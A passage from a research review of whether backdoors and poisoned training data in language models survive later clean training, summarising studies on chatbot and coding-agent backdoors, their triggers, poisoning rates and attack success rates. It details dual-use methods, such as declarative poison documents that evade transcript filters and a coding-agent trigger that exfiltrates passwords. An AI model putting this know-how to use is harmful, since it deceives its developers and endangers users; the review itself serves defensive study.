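|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that SFT often leaves behaviour shallowly suppressed and easy to reactivate. The table only partly supports this. The test had 200 questions, and the rate counts only those the model gets right without a hint, so the rise after SFT in GPT-OSS-20B is from about seven questions to about twelve. In Qwen3-4B, the rate rose less after SFT than after PEARL, and SFT also held up better when the researchers retrained the model on larger amounts of the original bad data.

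The evidence against SFT is stronger for a model with no trigger. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure computer code, after which 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, for example by encouraging something dangerous. SFT on general safety data lowered this to 3.6%, but training on 500 examples of insecure code then raised it to 9.6%, and 6,000 raised it to 17.4%. After PEARL, the rate stayed near zero even with 18,000 examples. This isn't a backdoor, and the retraining used far more examples than the handful of pictures in the image experiments. Insecure code had corrupted the original model, so a model that stays near zero after training on it is probably harder to corrupt than the original, much like Fu and Gao's harmless adapter.

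## Poison in pretraining data that survives later training

In the sleeper-agent experiments, researchers planted backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on data they controlled. Zhang and colleagues question whether real attackers would have that access. An outsider is more likely to reach the web text used in pretraining. Two studies with three authors in common tested poisoned pretraining data by training models from scratch. In the first, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts after SFT and DPO. In the second, a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's script survived SFT, DPO and RL, and worked best in the largest model.

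### Four target behaviours in chatbots

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the open OLMo design. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run. They poisoned 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, scattered at random. They estimate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's pretraining data.

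The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Chatbots mark each turn with fixed formatting called a chat template, and an outsider doesn't know which template a developer will choose, so the researchers used the templates of five existing models, all different from the one their own chatbots would use. After pretraining, they trained the models with SFT on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, then with DPO on data from the same sources.

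Separate models were trained for each of four target behaviours, the first of which was producing gibberish. An answer counted as gibberish if another language model gave it a perplexity above 100, meaning roughly that the average token had a probability below 1%. After SFT and DPO, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from unpoisoned ones.

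The second behaviour was to repeat the prompt, which could expose confidential instructions or private data. The measure was the share of the prompt $p$ that reappears, in order, in the output $y$:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(p,y)}{|p|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the two texts share, allowing gaps. The researchers used the highest LCS from up to ten outputs per prompt, because an attacker can ask repeatedly. They compared the result with a demanding baseline, an unpoisoned model given a handwritten request designed to extract its prompt. The smallest poisoned model leaked less than this baseline, and the larger ones leaked more.

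The third behaviour was to comply with harmful requests. The researchers added the trigger to requests from a standard safety test and used a classifier to count unsafe answers. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the unpoisoned models.

The fourth attack aimed to give the model false or biased beliefs, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that one brand of printer is better than another. It had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. For 100 pairs of products or facts, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the alternative. Poisoning consistently shifted these probabilities towards the attacker's choice, but the measure doesn't show what the model would write when answering freely.

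Zhang and colleagues conclude that three of the four attacks persisted. They count any measurable effect as persistence, from gibberish on nearly every triggered prompt to a bias in how a model compares two printers. They published only sample outputs for the models before SFT, so their results show how much of each effect remained after clean training but not how much that training removed.

The later paper *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors together in one pretraining run, but it evaluated the model without any safety tuning, so it doesn't fill this gap.

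### Why the harmful-compliance backdoor failed

In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues explained the failure by saying that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor, and they contrasted this with the sleeper-agent result. They withdrew that explanation in the version published at a conference in 2025. The models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there had been no working backdoor to remove.

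On the first reading, the experiment is evidence that ordinary safety training removes backdoors. The second reading, on which it provides almost no evidence about removal, seems more likely but has little published support. In one example, a 7B model that had not yet had any safety training rambled when given a triggered request for help with smuggling drugs.

After SFT and DPO, the trigger often made these models produce incoherent text, which the unpoisoned models did not do. Some link between the trigger and unusual output had survived, though not the one the attacker intended.

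Gibberish is much easier to learn because any string of random characters will do, whereas a harmful answer has to make sense and fit the request. The researchers lowered the poisoning rate for gibberish in steps and found that the backdoor clearly persisted at 0.001%, about one million tokens in 100 billion. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%. They didn't repeat this for the other behaviours, so the 0.001% result applies only to gibberish, which takes no skill to produce.

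Clean training may also counter the two behaviours to different degrees. The poisoned chats and the safety data drew on the same collection of harmful requests, so SFT taught safe answers to the kind of request that the attacker wanted the model to obey. The clean data did not counter the output of random characters as directly. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a larger model could have learned to comply with harmful requests and then lost that behaviour during SFT.

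### Agents that run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues moved from chatbots to command-line agents, which turn plain-language requests into commands that a computer executes. They tried to make the agent produce a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, and so can change what happens on the user's machine without changing the backdoor.

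The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The clean training had three stages:

1. SFT ran for five passes over about 150,000 examples, including command-line tasks, general requests and safe answers.
2. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety.
3. RL used GRPO on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

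The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a request without the attacker doing anything. After SFT, the largest model responded to test paths that were not in the poison 92.0% of the time, compared with 92.2% for paths it had seen, so it had learned a general pattern instead of a list of paths.

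They also compared two ways of writing the poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations, which follow the earlier study, are invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. Declarations are ordinary technical prose that presents the link between trigger and command as fact. They contain no conversation or chat template, so a filter that searches for suspicious transcripts would miss them.

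The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. The table gives the attack success rate after RL, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the rate for single attempts.

| Trigger | Poison | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | Declarations | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
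| Ordinary string | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Declarations | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary string with declarations is a strong backdoor by either measure. The rare string is much weaker, and its successes are concentrated on a few prompts. In one of the 4B runs it worked on 4.0% of single attempts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, 32 attempts would have succeeded on

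$$1-(1-0.04)^{32}\approx 73\%$$

of prompts, but the actual figure was 20.0%. Most prompts in that run probably had little or no chance of setting off the backdoor, however often an attacker tried.

### What the clean controls cover

The unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command, and the poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the test prompts, at most 0.06% of attempts produced the command. The poisoning also didn't show in standard benchmarks, where the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

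The controls are less complete for the ordinary string, because the researchers report no test in which the same requests contain another company's name. In the test prompts for this string, the user asks to have something set up, sometimes with a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is already close to what the user wants. The rare string appears beside unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs. The researchers excluded download and installation requests from those tasks because such requests might act as triggers on their own.

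Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the kind of request. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% also reflects differences in the tasks, not just the choice of trigger. The comparison between declarations and demonstrations doesn't have this problem, because the tests of both designs were equivalent for each trigger.

### Larger models

With declarations, the average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. They expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take much more pretraining than they could run.

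The trend is clearest for the ordinary string. After RL, the three 4B runs had success rates between 87.9% and 96.7%, above every run at the smaller sizes. But success rates at 1.7B ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, even though the training was identical. For the rare string, the ranges overlap, with 0.3% to 9.4% at 1.7B and 3.8% to 20.0% at 4B.

Two extra runs go against the trend. A 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents had a success rate of 20.8% with the rare string, while a 4B model trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents had a rate of only 0.8%. The smaller model's poisoning rate was two and a half times as high, which may explain part of the difference, and each figure comes from a single run. The two results also don't fit Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough for simpler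 target behaviours.

The chatbot study gives the trend only limited support. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but they saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Repeating a long prompt exactly takes some ability, so the smallest model may have done worse because it was less capable rather than because it had lost more of the backdoor. A similar doubt applies to the agents, because a model has to be able to write a working command before it can write the attacker's.

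### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

In most backdoor-removal experiments, the attack success rate starts high and clean training lowers it, but in the agents it usually started low and SFT raised it. The figures below are success rates for declarations within 32 attempts.

| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary string | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
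| 1.7B, ordinary string | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

A freshly pretrained model continues text. It hasn't yet learned to answer a message in the agent's chat template with a command, and it scores close to zero on harmless command-line tasks too. SFT teaches it the template and trains it to answer with commands. The link it learned in pretraining can then affect which command it writes.

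This account fits most but not all of the runs. The 30.2% average for the 4B model comes from three runs, at 1.3%, about 4% and 85.0%. In the 85.0% run, the backdoor worked in a template the model had not been trained to use. The researchers don't explain why that run was different.

A low ASR after pretraining is therefore poor evidence that a base model is safe, because the test may require the behaviour in a format the model can't yet use. This mismatch also makes persistence harder to measure. SFT uses far more examples than DPO or RL here, but it teaches the format while possibly weakening the backdoor, and the table shows only the combined effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing the base model in a format it already handles, such as by having it complete a technical document that contains the trigger.

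The later columns provide a cleaner test, because the model has already learned the format when DPO begins. DPO left the three figures almost unchanged, and RL slightly reduced two of them. But both stages used little data. DPO also had a learning rate of one millionth, a fortieth of the SFT rate. RL went through 200 tasks ten times and included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which would tend to preserve a backdoor along with the model's other behavior.

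### Does clean training teach a format and leave beliefs alone?

Hu and colleagues offer one possible reason why declarations did so much better. A demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, whereas a declaration teaches something more like a belief about which action a situation requires. Clean training then teaches the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct that belief.

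The experiments don't test this directly, because the researchers measured only the commands that the agents wrote. They didn't ask the models what the trigger meant, or add clean documents that contradict the rule. It is also unclear whether clean training overwrote the demonstrations. The ASR for the demonstrations was already close to zero after pretraining, so the models may never have learned a usable backdoor from them, as probably happened with harmful compliance in the chatbots. A test in the poison's own chat templates, before SFT, would help settle this.

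Backdoors taught through demonstrations can also persist. The gibberish backdoor came entirely from imitation chats, and it survived SFT, DPO and a change of template. If clean conversations easily overwrote learned responses, this backdoor should have been vulnerable too. Declarations may have a larger advantage when the target behaviour is a precise command than when it is random characters.

Other work supports the idea that documents can teach a model facts that affect its actions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70B Llama model on synthetic documents that treated false claims as true. The model used most of the claims in related tasks and defended them in debate, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were brittle. However, the model had already been trained as an assistant before it saw these documents, and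 these tests did not involve further clean training.

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used a training sequence closer to the agents'. They trained a 14B base model on documents that mention invented companies and products, then trained it on 200,000 clean examples of chat, science and software tasks. The model's belief in the inventions survived this later training. It still assigned a probability of 94% or more to their being real, compared with 53% for a control model that hadn't seen the documents.

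The behaviour described in the same documents, a concern for animal welfare, was less pronounced. The model scored 46 out of 100, against 29 for the control and 66 for a model trained on the documents after the clean training instead of before. This is consistent with clean training weakening a behaviour while leaving the related facts in place. An attacker needs a backdoored agent to act on what it has learned, so the facts alone are not enough.

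The researchers also tested a 120B model that another group had trained on documents about good values. Before SFT, it resorted to blackmail in a test scenario 0% of the time, while a control did so 19% of the time. After clean SFT, the rates were 31.5% and 37%. Most of the advantage was gone, so what a model learns from declarative documents does not always survive later training.

A lesson may be less likely to survive later training if it conflicts with what the model has already learned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. They trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with a particular style of ethical reasoning. After RL had taught it to hack, it used that style more often. When other documents presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model's answers in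 conversation agreed with them, but it still became broadly misaligned after the same RL.

Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one. A rule linking a file path to a command is new, and no clean example contradicts it, so if they are right, it should survive. But demonstrations plant the same new rule, so novelty may help explain why a backdoor lasts but not why declarations work better than demonstrations.

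Clean training can also correct what a model learned from documents if it covers the same subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9B models with extra declarative documents about how AI systems behave, then applied SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. After this later training, a model given documents about well-behaved AI still behaved better than the baseline, choosing the misaligned option 9% of the time against 34%. A model given documents about misbehaving AI was worse than the baseline before the later training, at 51% against 45%, but better than the baseline afterwards.

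As Jose and Stastny report, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that similar benefits disappeared in more realistic tests or after training for reasoning. These studies don't refute Hu and colleagues' explanation, because they concern broad behaviour rather than a single command tied to a trigger, but they do make it doubtful as a general rule. Clean training probably leaves the backdoor in place because the data contains nothing relevant to the trigger, whether or not the model holds anything like a belief.

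### Small models and short later training

The largest models in the two studies had 7 and 4 billion parameters, and each was trained on only 100 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues used around fourteen times as many SFT conversations as Hu and colleagues, on a model less than twice the size of the largest agent. Longer clean training might weaken the agents' backdoor, but if the trigger never appears in it, the backdoor might survive however long the training lasts.

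Hu and colleagues also skipped mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT in which many developers now train the model on extra high-quality text, so they don't know whether poison would survive it. Their RL tasks needed only one command each, while a working agent may learn from long sequences of actions. The attacker's command was also a fixed string, so the results don't show whether an attacker could plant an equally durable behaviour that requires judgement, such as adding a subtle flaw to whatever program the agent is editing.

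## Language-model backdoors that clean training removes

Some language-model backdoors are as easy to remove as those in small image classifiers. In 2023, one group removed a backdoor from a model pretrained for 400,000 steps by training it on ordinary text for another 500. Later groups brought the attack success rate close to zero by training models against the target behaviour, without including the trigger in the training data. Clean data on unrelated subjects worked much less well. In one set of experiments, a backdoor that had failed when the model was trained on poisoned data alone worked when clean data was mixed in.

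### Five hundred steps of ordinary text

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors in open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. Users got these models to classify text by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. The trigger was a single randomly chosen token, meant to make the model give one fixed label, such as "negative" for any film review.

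The researchers then trained a backdoored model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on three collections of ordinary text.

| GPT-Neo-2.7B | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| After training on web text | 13% | 86% |
| After training on books | 6% | 87% |
| After training on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

About 500 steps of clean training were enough, however long the attacker had spent training the backdoor in. Training on the Wikipedia articles removed less of the backdoor and also gave lower accuracy, below the model's level before the attack.

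The planting method may have made this an easy case. To preserve the model's other abilities, the attacker penalised any movement away from the original weights:

$$L(\hat\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\hat\theta$ for the backdoored ones, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. Weights backdoored this way stay close to weights that don't contain the backdoor, so clean training needs to change them less to remove it.

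The accuracy column suggests that training on books also eroded other recent learning. The attacker's examples had made the model better at classifying reviews, and the training on books undid more than half of that gain along with the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor could be revived.

### Clean data mixed with the poison, and clean data after it

The best-known result from Souly and colleagues seems to show that backdoors survive clean training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to make the models produce gibberish when triggered. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but wasn't reliable at any size with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the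 smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

It would be easy to conclude that clean data does nothing to a backdoor. But these models had almost no clean training after the poison. If $k$ documents fall at random positions, the average share of training left after the last one is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

For 250 documents this is 0.4%, or about one billion of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. The experiment shows that clean data doesn't dilute the poison, but not whether later clean data removes it.

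A fine-tuning experiment in the same study compared mixing clean data with poisoned data to training on clean data afterwards. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when three Latin-sounding words followed them. When they mixed the poisoned examples randomly into the clean data, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. When they put the poisoned examples first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

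The later examples were ordinary harmless requests, so the model lost the backdoor without further training to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama sleeper agents, because training on ordinary answers never stopped the backdoor in one model of the same size. Planting that backdoor took far more data than the roughly 2,000 harmful questions Souly and colleagues worked from. The amount of training used to plant the backdoor could explain the different results, although it had no effect in Kandpal and colleagues' experiments.

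Training on clean data before the poisoned data also gave Llama some protection. The more clean examples it had trained on first, the more poisoned examples an attacker needed at the end.

Souly and colleagues also tested later clean pretraining, using a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied how much of each batch they poisoned and how often they included a poisoned batch, until the ASR was close to 100%. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly in all three mixtures they tried, but at different rates. With only three cases, they don't say which kind of mixture makes the backdoor last longest.

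In a further run, Pythia received five batches made up entirely of poisoned examples near the end of pretraining. The attack success rate (ASR) then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would lower it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which probably slowed the decline.

The first steps of clean pretraining also helped the attacker by making a tester less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining quickly corrected this while the real trigger still worked.

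### Training against the target behaviour

The same researchers tried a stand-in for safety training. German answers represented harmful behaviour in these experiments, so their "simulated alignment" data paired German questions with English answers. They describe the data as opposing the target behaviour without including the trigger.

The researchers had planted the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, by adding the trigger to 90 or 180 of 10,000 English questions and translating the answers to those questions into German. About 100 alignment examples lowered the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

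A defender has to know that German is the problem to write such data. This is realistic for harmful requests, because developers already train their models to refuse them, but nobody would think of writing examples against an unknown attacker's download command. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed realistic post-training. They also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only an adapter, and backdoors in adapters were less persistent in the Llama experiments.

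Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used a procedure closer to a developer's. They trained Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. The attacker altered some of the refusals by adding "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

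Clean DPO on a public set of preferences for harmless answers then brought the ASR close to zero in all four models. In the smallest model, it did so even when the attacker had altered 4% of the refusals. PPO, a form of RL in which a separate reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers, worked just as well.

DPO had almost no effect on the command-line agents with poisoned pretraining data, even though those preference pairs were also about safety. But those pairs had nothing to do with whether to download a script, while the pairs here rewarded the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The learning rate here was also five times as high.

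Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on runs in which the attacker poisons the second stage as well:

- **DPO.** In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an ASR of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%.
- **PPO.** Poisoning 5% of the preferences achieved almost nothing alone, but it kept the SFT backdoor working in the larger models.

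These runs don't quite support the conclusion, because the second dose of poison reached a model whose backdoor was still fully working. They show that a little poison can protect a backdoor from removal, but not that it can revive one after clean training has removed it.

Another of their experiments is closer to a revival test. They poisoned the SFT data, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the preferences poisoned. The backdoor did not come back in Llama or in the largest Qwen model, although the same PPO poison had preserved it without DPO in between. That looks more like removal than deactivation. However, the researchers judged this run by how a clean reward model scored the answers. They also did not try the test that Min and colleagues used on image classifiers, which retrains the model on a handful of poisoned examples.

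### Clean data about something else

Clean training can also remove a backdoor for one kind of input but not for another. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to 5% of the positive reviews in SST2, a collection of short film reviews, and left the labels correct. The model learned to classify any review containing this phrase as positive.

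Their defender has no access to SST2 and fine-tunes the model on clean reviews from elsewhere. The table gives the ASR on four collections.

| Test reviews | Backdoored | After 20,000 Yelp reviews | After 20,000 Amazon reviews | After 100,000 Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 99.2% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 52.9% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 72.9% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
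| Yelp (restaurants) | 85.0% | 11.1% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Amazon (products) | 77.5% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 7.6% |

A defender who tested only on Yelp or Amazon reviews would think the repair had mostly worked, but the backdoor still succeeded more than half the time on short film reviews. A model nearly ten times as large behaved similarly, with an attack success rate of 65.1% on SST2 after the Yelp training.

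Raghuram and colleagues suggest that on SST2 the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in those reviews. Training on reviews without these words would then undo only part of what it had learned. IMDB reviews are also about films, and the ASR there fell almost as far as on Yelp, so the subject of the reviews can't have protected the backdoor. The wording or length of the SST2 reviews may have mattered.

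The backdoor in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) was even further from the clean data. Its trigger was a topic. The attacker publishes a set of problems with worked reasoning and, in 1% of them, alters the reasoning but not the question or final answer. For example, the altered reasoning for a chemistry problem refers to an invented textbook. A model trained on 1,000 such problems, ten of them altered, recommended the book in 79% of its answers about where to learn organic chemistry and never on other topics.

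The researchers trained a poisoned 14B model on an equally small set of clean problems for three more passes. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 81% to 80%, or one answer in the 100 they tested. They also applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to a 3B model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

| 3B model | ASR | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 60% | 63.8% |
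| After one pass of DPO | 56% | 61.8% |
| After two passes of DPO | 51% | 51.2% |

After the second pass, the model kept 80% of its mathematics score and 85% of its attack success rate (ASR). Leaving a fifth of requests unanswered, the trivial method that the Llama group used as a baseline, would have lowered the ASR more for the same loss in mathematics.

Chaudhari and colleagues think the mathematics pairs conflicted with the reasoning style the model had just learned, and so weakened its good and bad behaviours together. They suggest that removing the backdoor without this damage would take specially chosen preference data. The results of Sanderson and colleagues are consistent with that suggestion, since their preference pairs dealt with the behaviour itself. But safety data are unlikely to help remove a backdoor that makes a model recommend a book, because recommending a book isn't normally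 harmful.

### Clean data that makes a backdoor work

Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists still answered Michael in English.

They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users, or for nobody in particular, without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Extra training can't explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, and training on 100,000 of Michael's lists without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

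The researchers found the same effect in three other settings.

| Trigger and target behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| The name Michael; writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| A prompt asking the model only to pass a grading script; misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A white patch; classifying a digit as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The last row shows the rate for the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 in an MNIST classifier. The attacker had put the patch only on the digits 0 to 4, and the network almost always classified those as 7 when they had the patch, with or without clean data. The clean data therefore spread an existing backdoor to new digits.

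Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, two things always occur together, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael). The model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it takes a smaller change to the weights to credit the task, which is present in every part of the example. In conversation there is no list to continue, so nothing happens. Clean lists without German rule out the task and leave only the name. The strength of the backdoor is then

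$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned task. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. They chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 0% and 72% is no test of the theory.

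The role of $q$ is easier to test. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the German answers disappeared, as the formula predicts. But in the grading-script experiment, general instructions raised the rate of misaligned answers somewhat, to 9.7%. The formula also doesn't explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data when there was enough poison.

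In all these experiments, the clean data was mixed in with the poison. The regression also fits all the examples at once, so it doesn't cover clean training that comes later. But a clean example doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly strengthen or weaken the link between the trigger and German. If the same is true of real networks, clean data that arrives after the poison shouldn't create a backdoor in this way, and it could remove one only by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other behaviour.

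Developers often reuse old data in later training, which can mix poisoned examples with clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by training their 14B model on new clean problems together with the original poisoned set. The attack success rate afterwards was 83%.

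## Coding agents trained on a backdoored base model

In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues found that clean training removed most of a backdoor but not all of it. They planted the same backdoor in three coding models and then trained them as a developer might, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with reinforcement learning (RL). SFT cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and RL then left that rate almost unchanged. RL may be worse than SFT at removing backdoors, but it also changed the weights much less, and the finished agents could fix very few bugs.

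### SFT followed by RL

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a request, such as fixing a reported bug. The trigger was a comment containing the words TEST MODE, next to a line of code in the task description or in something the agent read while working. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that sends a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker. An attacker could leave the comment in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it.

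The researchers used Qwen coder models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example had a context containing the trigger and the malicious command as the response, and the other had the same context without the trigger and a normal response. The developer's SFT then ran for 3,000 updates, nearly five passes over 5,000 recorded sessions in which an agent had solved its task. RL used GRPO for 150 steps on 1,600 bug-fixing tasks. A fix earned full reward, an unsuccessful patch earned partial credit for resembling the correct one, and an agent that produced no patch earned nothing. The attacker's examples and the developer's SFT sessions came from different tasks.

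To measure the ASR, the researchers inserted the trigger into 100 unfinished sessions and had the model write the next step. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the session. In another test, it appeared at the first eligible point, so the agent had little earlier work to go on.

| Model | As supplied, random position | After SFT | After RL | After SFT, first position | After RL, first position |
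|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Without the trigger, none of the models issued the command on any of the 100 matching inputs at any point measured during RL.

The 30B model's rise from 6% to 12% is six more sessions out of 100, which could be chance. But in an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, with the data divided differently, the 7B model's first-position ASR rose from 51% to 70% during RL, which is harder to dismiss as chance. They say they don't know what causes these increases or whether they would recur.

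The effect of SFT also varied between the earlier version and the main experiment. With the same training settings, random-position ASR after SFT was 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model in the earlier version, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Some of the data overlapped in the earlier version, which may have helped the backdoor survive.

Another 3,100 SFT updates on the same sessions lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 800 more updates on the same sessions left it at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new sessions lowered it to 2%. The new sessions were failed attempts and that run was longer, so the novelty of the data may not be the only reason for the larger drop. Still, the result fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion about image classifiers that fine-tuning changes little once a network fits its clean data.

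These extra runs weaken the contrast between SFT and RL. After the first 3,000 updates, more SFT on familiar data removed only slightly more of the remaining backdoor than RL did. SFT may have already removed the part that was easy to remove before RL began.

### Agents that fix few bugs

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems. The table shows the share that each model solved.

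| Model | Before the backdoor | As supplied | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The 30B model lost most of its ability when the backdoor was planted, and later training did not restore it. A developer who compared the model with the original would probably have rejected it. Its reward rose during RL, but it solved slightly fewer test problems afterwards. Because RL did not make it better at new tasks, the agent's unchanged ASR is weak evidence about whether the backdoor would survive more effective RL.

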